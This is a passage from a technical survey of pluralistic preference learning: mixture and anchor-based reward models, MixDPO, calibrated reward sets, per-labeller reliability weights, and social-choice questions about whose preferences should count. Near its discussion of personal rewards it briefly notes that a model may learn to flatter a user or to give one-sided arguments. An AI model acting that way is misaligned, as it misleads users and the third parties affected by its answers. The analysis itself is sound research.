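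Their alternative learns a set of complete reward functions or policies, each of which should suit one hidden group. It starts with random candidates. To select one, the algorithm shuffles the comparisons and works through them in order, discarding every candidate that ranks the current pair differently from the labeller. If that would discard all the remaining candidates, it keeps them all and moves to the next comparison. When two labellers contradict each other, the earlier comparison takes priority, so repeated shuffles select candidates that reflect different preferences. The algorithm then makes small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process.

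Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that each hidden group's best policy is Pareto optimal with respect to the comparisons, which roughly means that no other policy satisfies all the same comparisons plus at least one other. The proof assumes noise-free labels. With real labels, a careless click that comes early in the shuffled order can affect the result as much as a sincere minority's choice.

### Fixing the scale with anchors

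Another weakness of the mean-and-variance model is that comparisons can't show how large the spread is. If A's mean is 1, B's mean is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that A will win 76% of the time. Multiplying all four numbers by 10 gives the same prediction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out to fix this.

Scaling all the scores by the same factor would leave r² unchanged. But labellers only compare outputs for the same prompt, so each prompt's scores could be scaled by a different factor without changing any predicted choice. The comparisons therefore give no firm basis for deciding which of two prompts is more divisive. Only the network's tendency to treat similar prompts similarly keeps their scales consistent.

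Fang and colleagues add judgements of single outputs against two fixed thresholds, which they call anchors. Labellers might say, for example, whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. Call the thresholds t₁ and t₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of labellers who place the output above each. Converting each share to a position on the standard bell curve, z = Φ⁻¹(q), gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

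s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "excellent" are −1 and 1. If 84% of labellers call an answer at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. One threshold would not be enough, because a low share above it could come from a low mean or a different spread.

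The training loss combines the error on comparisons with the error in predicting whether each output falls below, between or above the two thresholds. In a simulation with known means and spreads, the anchored model recovered both, while the model without anchors did not.

The experiments on real preference data tested something different, because the anchors did not come from people. The researchers scored every answer with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models, and set the two thresholds so that a quarter of the scores fell below the lower one and a quarter above the higher one. These judges set the scale, but because they give each answer a single score, they supply no information about how much people disagree over it. The labellers' disagreement still enters through their split votes on comparisons.

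An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref reached 72.6% accuracy on the standard RewardBench test with the Bradley–Terry model, 78.3% with means and variances, and between 80.7% and 83.1% with anchors. Trained on HelpSteer2 instead, it reached 87.1%, 88.2% and between 87.6% and 88.8%. Some of the gain may be knowledge copied from the judge, Skywork, which scored 93.1% on its own, about ten points more than the MultiPref model that learned from its anchors. The researchers did not train a Bradley–Terry model on the same extra labels, which would have helped show how much of the gain came from the labels themselves.

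Anchors from people would test the idea properly, but if labellers meant different things by "acceptable", the spread of preferences would look wide even if they agreed about the answers.

### Letting preference strength vary

The fixed number τ that DPO uses to turn differences between log-ratios into reward gaps, often 0.1, also controls how decisively labellers should choose between two outputs. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let it vary, borrowing an idea from economists who study how consumers choose. Their method takes the same comparisons as DPO. With d for the difference between the log-ratios and b for the preference strength, it predicts

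P(labeller chooses A over B) = average of σ(b × d) over the distribution of b

Training fits the policy and the distribution of b together. One version uses a log-normal distribution and estimates the average from 16 random draws at each step. Another uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. Both distributions allow only positive values of b.

Letting preference strength b vary makes surprising choices less improbable under the model. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5. A should then win 77% of the time when d is 1 and 82% when d is 3. A fixed b that also gave 77% when d is 1 would give 97% when d is 3. If a few labellers choose B when d is 3, they therefore push the policy strongly towards B under a fixed b, but less so under a varying b, because weak preferences can explain their choices.

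Imai and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. On PRISM, the small model Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of the time with DPO, 59.6% with the log-normal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. The gains for a Llama model were under three points and not statistically significant. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version did much worse than DPO, winning 58.2% of the time against DPO's 69.3% for Pythia, and 54.9% against 71.6% for Llama. These two results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of MixDPO as behaving like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform.

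The researchers also propose using the variance of b to measure how much preferences vary in a dataset. As they expected, the variance fell faster during training on HH-RLHF than on PRISM or Community Alignment. But the average b was also lower on HH-RLHF, and doubling every d while halving every b would leave the predicted choices unchanged. A lower variance may therefore reflect a different scale rather than less varied preferences.

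The larger limitation is that b is never negative, so if d is positive, everyone in the model leans towards A, some strongly and others barely. If 73 people always want A and 27 always want B, MixDPO can only represent the 27 as having weak preferences for A. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model variation in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

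### Matching the split of votes

A set of several reward functions can represent opposed views directly. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and ask that the set reproduce the vote on every comparison. If 70% of labellers prefer A to B, the functions that rank A above B should have a total weight of 0.7. The calibration error is

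average over comparisons of (weight ranking A above B − share of labellers preferring A)²

The researchers proved that a small set of reward functions is enough, since the number needed grows at most in proportion to 1/error, however many labellers there are. Finding a set with no error is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, so they build an approximate set step by step. They train the first reward model on the vote shares, train the next on whatever the first got wrong, recalculate the weights and repeat. This requires several labels per comparison, but not the labellers' names.

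The researchers tested sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets, in one of which the "labellers" were reward models. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward function could achieve, and improvement slowed after about six. This is a weak baseline, because the researchers count a single reward function as giving all its weight to one answer. If 70% of labellers choose answer A and 30% choose B, its squared error is at least 0.09, whereas a Bradley–Terry model that predicted a 70% chance of choosing A would have no error. The advantage of a set is that a developer can train a separate policy on each reward function, then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or choose one at random according to the weights.

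Such policies need not correspond to real groups. Suppose half the population ranks three outputs A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. A set of reward functions that matches the second population is therefore perfectly calibrated to the first. But it would produce a policy that favours B, which is nobody's first choice in the first population, and none that favours C, the first choice of half the people in it. Halpern and colleagues state that recovering the true groups from such data is impossible, and that matching the pairwise splits doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices. They suggest collecting rankings or best-of-several choices to capture first choices.

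A calibrated set could also contain a reward function that most people would find objectionable. The researchers proved that functions that disagree with the population far more often than necessary can have only limited total weight, and that removing them raises the calibration error by a limited amount. Removal depends on how unusual a view is, so it could exclude the views of a sincere minority along with those of vandals.

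### Steering a policy with a new user's answers

Splitting labellers into groups is unnecessary if a developer can work out what each new user wants from a few questions. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that attempts this for simulated robots and vehicles. The training data are anonymous comparisons between trajectories, which are records of what a robot did over a period of time. A network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, then reduces these differences to a few directions. The method keeps each direction and its reverse, because one person may want more of what another wants less of.

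A new user then answers some comparisons. The better a direction predicts the answers, the more weight it gets. A direction unrelated to the answers gets about the same weight as its reverse, so the two cancel out. The developer combines the weighted directions into a personal reward and trains a policy on it.

The hardest tests used a simulated kitchen, where each simulated user wanted a robot arm to do one task, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. The table compares the method with a single pooled reward and with a version that used labellers' identities in training.

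| | Two tasks | Three tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's choices predicted, single reward | 50.0% | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| User's choices predicted, anonymous data | 90.4% | 82.7% | 72.2% |
| User's choices predicted, identities known | 100% | 84.1% | 78.4% |
| Robot does the right task, single reward | 27% | 18% | 0% |
| Robot does the right task, anonymous data | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| Robot does the right task, identities known | 83% | 80% | 66% |

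With three tasks, the anonymous version predicted choices almost as accurately as the version with identities, but the robot policy it produced succeeded less than a third as often. It did better on a simpler task in which a robot arm reached for one of four targets, scoring 28.6 points, compared with 16.7 for the single reward and 31.7 for the version with identities. Users also had to answer many questions, from 15 in the two-task kitchen to 180 in the four-task one.

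The anonymous version may learn little from the crowd's preferences. Reversing a label flips the sign of one difference but doesn't change how far that difference is from zero along any direction. The labels can therefore influence the directions only through the average difference, which principal component analysis normally subtracts, and which is close to zero anyway if labellers want opposite things. In this version, the network that describes the trajectories doesn't use the labels either. Most of the information about preferences must then come from the new user's answers. Kalra and colleagues use the crowd's data mainly to find ways in which trajectories differ, some of which may not matter to anyone.

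### What a wide spread can mean

All these methods start from the split of votes. Saravanan and colleagues showed that this split can't distinguish lasting disagreement from wavering or from forced choices by people with no preference. Given a 50–50 split, distributional preference learning could produce the same wide spread in all three cases, and a calibrated set of rewards could contain the same two opposed functions. If the disagreement isn't lasting, the developer would be building policies for groups that don't exist.

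Manipulation can also look the same. If 10 of 100 labellers always choose the output more favourable to rent caps to steer the model, a calibrated set may give a tenth of its weight to a reward function that favours caps. A developer who picks a policy at random for each conversation would then use the manipulators' preferred policy in about a tenth of conversations. Ten sincere supporters of rent caps would get the same share, and many people would say they should.

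## Learning a reward for each labeller or group

If developers store a labeller ID with each comparison, they can see which choices came from the same person and try to learn what that person wants. How much this helps depends on the kind of disagreement. If 70% of labellers always want A and the rest always want B, a model that gives everyone A satisfies 70% of them, while a model that adapts to each user can satisfy everyone. If instead every labeller chooses A 70% of the time and B otherwise, adapting to each user doesn't help.

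### One reliability number per labeller

The simplest model keeps a single shared reward r and adds one number, β, for each labeller k:

P(labeller k chooses A over B) = σ(β_k × (r(A) − r(B)))

β measures how reliably a labeller picks the higher-reward output, and it is 0 for a labeller who clicks at random. Training estimates the rewards and every labeller's β together, so a labeller with a low β has little influence on the rewards. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives this as the reason such models combine crowd judgements well.

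*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows how to compare labellers who have judged the same pair many times. If a labeller picks the better output with probability p, then β times the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). That value is 2.20 for a labeller who picks the better output 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who picks it 60% of the time, so the first labeller's β is about five times the second's.

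CrowdBT, a method from 2013, instead gives each worker a quality score between 0 and 1, as *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes. With q for the score, the probability of choosing A is

q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

A worker with a q of 1 follows the shared reward, one with 0.5 gives useless answers, and one with 0 follows it in reverse. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) replaces q with a table of how often a labeller gives each label for each true preference. This table can also record systematic errors.

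All these methods assume that each comparison has a true answer. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) proves that labellers with different positive values of β will eventually reveal the true reward, but only if they all share it.

Suppose ten labellers compare pairs of outputs. In half of the comparisons, one output is more accurate than the other. In the other half, one output opposes rent caps and the other supports them. Seven labellers pick the more accurate output 90% of the time and the output opposing caps 90% of the time. Two are equally likely to pick the more accurate output but support caps, so they pick the output opposing them only 10% of the time. The tenth chooses at random.

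| | Accuracy comparisons | Rent-cap comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for the more accurate output, or against caps | 86% | 70% |
| Reward gap with all labellers treated alike | 1.82 | 0.85 |
| Reward gap with a β for each labeller | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The two supporters of caps agree with the majority on exactly half the comparisons, so the model gives them a β of 0, the same as the random clicker. The rewards then look as though every competent labeller opposed caps, and the model also discards the two supporters' good judgements about accuracy.

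*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a version in which β can be negative. If the two supporters had compared only outputs about rent caps, they would get a β of −1, and each of their votes for caps would count as evidence against caps. This makes sense for a saboteur or someone who misread the instructions, but not for a sincere supporter. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β also leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the labellers' choices alone cannot determine which signs are correct. Developers have to make an assumption about whom to trust, such as that most labellers are right, because a policy trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite of what was intended.

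Several methods can limit the damage. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets β vary with the prompt, which would preserve the two supporters' judgements about accuracy but still treat them as careless about rent caps. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, keeps each clinician's equivalent of β between 0.5 and 2, so nobody's answers can lose all their influence. Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting labellers by how consistent they are with themselves. In the example, everyone except the random clicker would contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, so the two supporters would keep their full weight, but so would a consistent manipulator.

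### Sorting labellers into types

A mixture model assumes that labellers fall into a few types, each with its own reward. The developer doesn't know each labeller's type, and usually estimates it by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing each person's type and refitting each type's reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) combines EM with DPO, so that each type gets its own policy without a separate reward model.

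The expectation step calculates the probability that a labeller belongs to each type:

P(type k | choices) ∝ share of type k × product of the probabilities that type k would make each choice

Suppose the current estimate is that 30% of labellers belong to type 1 and 70% to type 2. A labeller makes a choice that type 1 would make 90% of the time and type 2 only 20% of the time. The probability that this labeller belongs to type 1 rises from 0.3 to

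0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

After a second choice of the same kind, the probability is 0.3 × 0.81 / (0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.04) = 0.90. For a labeller whose only choice was the opposite one, it would be 0.05.

The maximisation step uses these probabilities as weights. The comparison from the labeller with a 0.66 probability of being type 1 counts as 0.66 of a comparison when the developer trains type 1's policy, and as 0.34 of one when training type 2's. The new estimate of type 1's share is the average probability across labellers, which would be 0.54 if the pool contained only the three labellers above. The developer then repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

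EM can converge to a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess, so Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by a simpler clustering method. They acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into types.

### One choice from each person

EM needs either several choices from each person or a different kind of question. If each person makes only one choice between two outputs, knowing who made each choice adds no information. In an extreme case from Chidambaram and colleagues, half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, so every pair of outputs splits the vote 50–50, as it would if nobody had any preference.

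Asking labellers to choose among three outputs can solve the problem. Suppose half of labellers give a long answer a reward of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, while the other half reverse these rewards. Labellers as a whole will still split evenly between any two of the answers. But if each labeller picks a favourite from all three, and choices follow the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, only 12% will pick the medium answer, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

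Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from economics to show that this works generally. If unlimited people each choose once from three options, their choices are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires rewards to be weighted sums of known features, the outputs to vary enough in those features, and the outputs that people see to be unrelated to their preferences.

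It also relies on the assumed formula for how an individual's choices vary. If each labeller's taste for long or short answers changed at random from one question to the next, asking each of them for a single three-way choice would produce the same 12%. Saravanan and colleagues describe their own question, whether disagreement persists at all, as the more basic one. Answering it still requires asking the same people more than once.

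A developer who uses only pairwise comparisons can recover one person's reward from many varied comparisons, but needs at least as many as the reward has adjustable weights. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight language model from 2023, has 4,096 features for a reward model to weight, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Few people will answer thousands of questions, so practical methods have to describe each person with far fewer numbers.

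### Types that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture without labellers' identities. Their model contains several rewards, and a small network called a router decides from the prompt how much weight each gets:

P(A over B) = sum over k of [weight of reward k for this prompt × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))]

Because this stage treats every comparison separately, it generally can't identify which choices came from the same person. The researchers therefore add a second stage, in which the router also receives a description of what the user wants, such as scientific rigour. They train the router on 50 examples for each criterion. It gives more weight to the rewards that predicted the choices in these examples well, while the rewards stay fixed.

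*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robots, using real labels from up to 100 people. Its router takes only the robot's trajectory as input, so a given trajectory gets the same reward for every user. The model may still cope better with conflicting labels.

### Shared features and personal weights

In a reliability model, everyone's rewards are multiples of the same list. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, connect the task of estimating such a model to matrix sensing, which means recovering a large table with a simple structure from limited measurements. A richer model keeps the table simple but lets people differ in more than one way. It describes each output by a short list of features and gives each person h a weight for every feature:

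reward for person h = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_d × feature d

This is called a low-rank model because a few features generate everyone's rewards. Two features, accuracy and opposition to rent caps, are enough to describe all ten labellers in the earlier example. The majority has weights of 2.2 and 2.2, the two supporters of caps have 2.2 and −2.2, and the random clicker has 0 and 0. Training learns the features from the comparisons, so nobody has to name them.

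Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, derived an error bound for rewards learned this way. The bound has two main parts. The part from learning the features shrinks with the total number of comparisons, so everyone's answers help. The part from learning a person's weights shrinks only with the number of comparisons each person makes, and it grows with the number of features. To adapt to someone new, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. The analysis assumes that labellers' tastes vary along every feature, since a developer can't learn about a taste that nobody in the pool has.

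When people give too few answers even for this, Park and colleagues suggest grouping them into clusters and fitting one reward per cluster. If 1,000 people make 20 comparisons each, a reward for one person is fitted to only 20 comparisons, while a reward for one of ten equal clusters is fitted to 2,000. Larger clusters make the estimates more stable but ignore more of the differences between their members.

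Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed labelling budget. They bounded the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people. The main term in the bound is proportional to

√((variation within a person / answers per person + variation between people) / number of people)

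For a fixed total number of answers, it is better to recruit more people than to ask each person more questions, because more answers per person reduce only the variation within each person's answers, not the variation between people. If the two kinds of variation are equal, the main term of the bound is about a third as large with 1,000 people answering 10 questions each as with 100 people answering 100 each. The bound is smallest with one answer per person, but collecting only one would run into the problem that Chidambaram and colleagues identified. The bound shows how well training error predicts error on new people, not whether the data contain enough information to learn individual tastes.

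Barreto and colleagues tested their model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers, using simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a person outside the training pool, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. It adapted well with 30 choices, and more helped only slightly. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model did not improve on the ordinary model, which suggests that developers need to know which labeller made each choice when they first train the features.

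### Inferring a taste from a few answers

Instead of fitting weights for each new user, a developer can train a network to infer a user's taste directly. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use an encoder, a network that turns a handful of someone's comparisons into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that stands for their taste. The reward model then takes z as an extra input. Training maximises

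average of log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) − penalty

where the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard one. It discourages the encoder from reading too much into a few answers. Because the encoder produces a distribution, it also shows how uncertain it is about a person, and the developer can pick the questions that would reduce the uncertainty most. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many.

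Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different people, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. They replace each output's reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that output to others in the data. This average is a personal Borda count, which puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. Like any Borda count, it depends on the outputs in the comparison set and largely hides how strongly people feel.

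Language models can also adapt to examples in their input without retraining, which is called in-context learning. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a simulated person's choices and asked them to predict another. Neither did better than chance. These were leading models in 2024 but are now far behind the best, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

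Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, specifically for this task. They proved that its predictions can stay wrong for some people, even with unlimited answers. The transformer averages a person's answers and multiplies the average by fixed numbers to get that person's weights. But the average levels off as preferences get stronger. If there is only one feature and it differs by 1 in every comparison, the average is 0.46 for someone whose weight is 1 and 0.96 for someone whose weight is 4. Multiplying by the number that gives the correct weight for the first person would give the second person a weight of 2.1 instead of 4.

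Sun and colleagues conclude that choices between two outputs are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to new people, but their proof covers only a transformer with a single, simplified layer. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons do determine a person's weights when rewards have this form, so the limitation comes from the network, not the data.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They report that this improved predictions on both synthetic data and real human decisions. The method could backfire with paid labellers, because someone who clicks without reading also answers quickly and might seem to have strong preferences.

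### How much accuracy personal rewards add

The table compares these methods with a single reward or a single DPO policy. It shows the percentage of choices each predicted correctly, averaged over groups or criteria.

| Method | Whose choices | Answers used to adapt or fit | Single | Group or personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Simulated people from four countries | 32 per person | 73.0% | 73.5% |
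| Chidambaram and colleagues, three options | Three simulated personalities | 1 per person | 57.0% | 60.1% |
| Shen and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Five rating criteria | 50 per criterion | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Shen and colleagues, RPR | Nine rating criteria | 50 per criterion | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Poddar and colleagues | Two simulated users | 2 to 8 per user | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Poddar and colleagues | Four simulated users | 2 to 8 per user | 53.5% | 61.5% |

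The largest gains come from tests that were nearly impossible for a single reward. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who cared only about helpfulness and one who cared only about honesty, and removed every comparison on which the two agreed. The users always disagreed on the remaining comparisons, so a model that couldn't tell them apart was bound to score about 50%. With four users, who agreed more often, the gain fell from 25 points to 8. Barreto and colleagues' model scored almost the same as Poddar and colleagues' on a close copy of the four-user test.

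The 16-point gain on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison comes with a stated criterion, also depends on a weak baseline. When both were trained on a much larger collection of pooled comparisons, a single reward scored 80% on the same test and the mixture scored 81%.

Chidambaram and colleagues found almost no gain from training separate policies when their simulated people resembled a real population. They generated this data from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Even separate policies trained with full knowledge of each person's country averaged only 74.0% accuracy, one point above the single policy. Their other test simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Asking labellers to pick a favourite from three responses raised accuracy for the two opposite personalities by 5 to 7 points but lowered it for the third by 3. In both tests, the researchers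 judged each group by whichever policy suited it best, which favours methods with several policies.

None of the comparisons in the table tests whether a model can predict an individual person's choices. HelpSteer2 contains real people's ratings, but the "users" in that test are criteria such as correctness and verbosity. Barreto and colleagues came somewhat closer by using existing reward models, trained on human preferences, as stand-ins for people. Their method matched or beat a single reward in most cases after 50 answers. But each stand-in reflects an average of many people's preferences, and the researchers removed the comparisons on which the stand-ins mostly agreed.

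*PEBS* (2026) cites a benchmark of individual users' preferences on which the best reward models reached 75.9%. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, and the repeated labels that Abercrombie and colleagues collected on offensive messages give a rough idea of how much. If everyone were equally consistent and every message equally divisive, a perfect shared model would predict about 80% of those answers and a perfect personal model about 85%. Personalisation may help more with comparisons between chatbot answers, but testing it on simulated people who are perfectly consistent will overstate its benefit.

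### The costs of knowing who answered

Learning a personal reward takes a lot of data from each person. Participants in PRISM held about five conversations each. Those in Community Alignment made about 65 comparisons each, more than the 30 answers that worked well in Barreto and colleagues' simulations. A chatbot user who occasionally presses thumbs-up provides much less data.

*PEBS* deals with sparse data by partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the average of the group. In the simplest version, the weight on a person's own answers is

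variance between people / (variance between people + variance of one answer / number of answers)

If the variance of one answer is ten times the variance between people, the estimated reward for someone who gives five answers is based one third on those answers and two thirds on the group average. With 50 answers, the weight on their own answers rises to five sixths. This prevents extreme estimates based on a few answers, but it means that a member of a minority who answers only a few questions is treated mostly like the majority.

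These methods also pose a privacy risk, because developers must link a person's answers over time. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can use a code instead of a name, and that a user's device could learn the small set of personal weights locally. Poddar and colleagues' method needs no demographic information. But weights that accurately predict someone's reaction to answers about religion or rent caps reveal that person's views, even without a name attached. As these methods get better at working from a few answers, developers will need less information from a person to infer the rest.

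The types that a mixture model finds may not match any real community. The developer chooses the number of types, and training defines them by whatever best predicts labellers' choices. Labellers often disagree about length, so a model with two types might well separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones. Each type would then include both landlords and tenants, and neither would represent either community's interests.

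Finally, a personal reward can accurately learn selfish or harmful preferences. Shen and colleagues warn that their mixture may learn malicious preferences, and suggest testing each reward on safety datasets and switching off any that favour unsafe answers. These tests might catch a reward that favours dangerous instructions, but not one that favours flattery, which a user may sincerely enjoy, or arguments that suit a landlord. Personal rewards are usually judged by how well they predict the user's choices, so a model that learns to give the landlord only arguments against rent caps counts as a success.

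This is mostly the landlord's own business if the landlord is the only one who reads the answers. It matters more when the answers affect someone else. Suppose the landlord asks for a letter to a tenant who is behind on the rent. A reward fitted to everyone's comparisons gives some weight to people who have been in the tenant's position, but a reward fitted only to the landlord's choices gives them only as much weight as the landlord does.

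## Whose preferences should count, and with what weight

A model's outputs can affect people other than the user. When a landlord uses a model to write to a tenant, for example, the tenant has no say in how the model writes the letter. A developer therefore needs some way to take several people's interests into account, and could try pooling labellers' comparisons. The result depends on whether each labeller is answering "which do you want?" or "which is best for everyone?", because pooling the first kind of answer combines what labellers want for themselves, while pooling the second combines their opinions about what is best for everyone.

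### Interests and judgements

Suppose a city council will follow a model's advice on rent caps. Labellers compare an output in favour of caps with one against, and each considers only their own finances. Caps are worth 1 to each tenant and cost each landlord 5. If a tenth of residents are landlords and the rest are tenants, the average gain from caps is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 per resident. This average is impartial even though no labeller was, because it counts everyone's gains and losses equally.

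This works only if the labellers are a representative sample of the residents and the developer knows how much each of them would gain or lose. If 40% of the labellers were landlords, the average would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, and the model would advise against caps. If each landlord lost 12 from caps, the average would be slightly negative even with a representative sample, although 90% of labellers would still choose the output in favour of caps. As the college grant example showed, comparisons are a poor record of how strongly people feel.

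A judgement about what is best for everyone is a different kind of evidence. It can be mistaken, and asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. For example, if each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance. A developer who wants judgements needs informed and independent judges more than a representative sample. The landlord's stake is what the developer is trying to measure with the first question, but it is a source of error in answers to the second.

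Impartial judges can still disagree. Elster (1986) sees no reason to expect people to agree on what counts as a just redistribution, even if they set aside their wish to benefit from it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a person's welfare preferences, which concern only their own well-being, from their all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. A training method may collect neither kind. For example, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Their answers would be good evidence about their immediate welfare, but not about whether they think such a model should exist.

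Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the contractors who compare outputs for RLHF usually judge them against a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up is more likely to be reporting personal satisfaction. A developer who pools the two kinds of label combines answers to different questions.

### The mixed-motivation problem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, typically treats votes as narrowly self-interested preferences, according to *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*. In 1994 the philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed that a vote can go wrong when only some voters are self-interested. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises his example. Of 100 people, 40 would gain from option X and vote for it. The other 60 would gain from Y, but they vote for whichever option they believe is best for everyone,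 and 20% of them believe that this is X. X therefore wins with 40 + 12 = 52 votes, even though it benefits only a minority and only 20 of the 100 people believe it is best for everyone.

| How the 100 people vote | Votes for X | Votes for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows their own interest | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone follows their view of the common good | 20 | 80 |
| X's beneficiaries follow their interest, the rest their view of the common good | 52 | 48 |

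If the 100 people were labellers and X and Y were outputs, a single fitted reward would be higher for X than for Y by log(52/48), or 0.08. With τ = 0.1, a policy that initially produced both equally often would end up producing X 2.2 times as often as Y. Asking everyone either question would have favoured Y.

The mixture does this much damage because the people who vote selfishly are the ones who gain from X. If people in both groups were equally likely to vote selfishly, X would get between 20 and 40 votes and lose. Wolff's pattern seems realistic, though, since people with a lot at stake have the most reason to answer out of self-interest. A landlord who could lose a large part of their income may think mainly about that loss, while a tenant who would save a few dollars a month can more easily consider the question on its merits.

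A developer could ask each labeller both questions and store the answers separately. That would at least show where the answers differ, but it depends on labellers following the instruction, and the students in Klockmann and colleagues' dictator games were no less selfish when they knew their choices would affect others.

### Which preferences to leave out

There may be reasons not to count some preferences, even when labellers report them truthfully. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If only the strength of a desire mattered, A's wish about B's reading would count for more than his wish about his own.

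The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, from external preferences, which are about what others should have. He argued in 1977 that counting external preferences gives some people more than their share of influence. In an example close to one of his, 55 residents would use a new theatre and 45 would use a new swimming pool, but ten of the theatre-goers admire athletes and vote for the pool for the swimmers' sake. The pool wins by 55 votes to 45 because only the swimmers have admirers who vote on their behalf.

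Other filters exclude malicious preferences. Although the economist John Harsanyi thought that morality consists in maximising average utility, he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin 2010, first published in 1986) gives the basic reason, which is that a theory based only on satisfying wants can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging that person's sadism.

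The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced against a small minority that merely knowing of its presence upsets them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses this case alongside a defence of utilitarianism by R. M. Hare, who thought that real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. Chang replies that it needn't be intense if enough people feel it. If removing the minority raises the utility of each member of the majority by 1 and lowers that of each victim by 1,000, total utility rises once the majority is more than 1,000 times as large. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily face ratios like that, for instance over whether it should tell jokes about a small ethnic group.

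None of these filters would remove the landlord's preference against rent caps, which is personal and not malicious. There is also a case for counting it. Turner (2024) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that everyone ought to have a voice in affairs in which they are "directly interested". Turner adds that if votes matter only because they lead to good government, there is no robust reason to include people whose votes make it worse. Likewise, a developer who treats labels purely as evidence about the common good has no reason to keep a labeller who judges badly, even one who has the most to lose.

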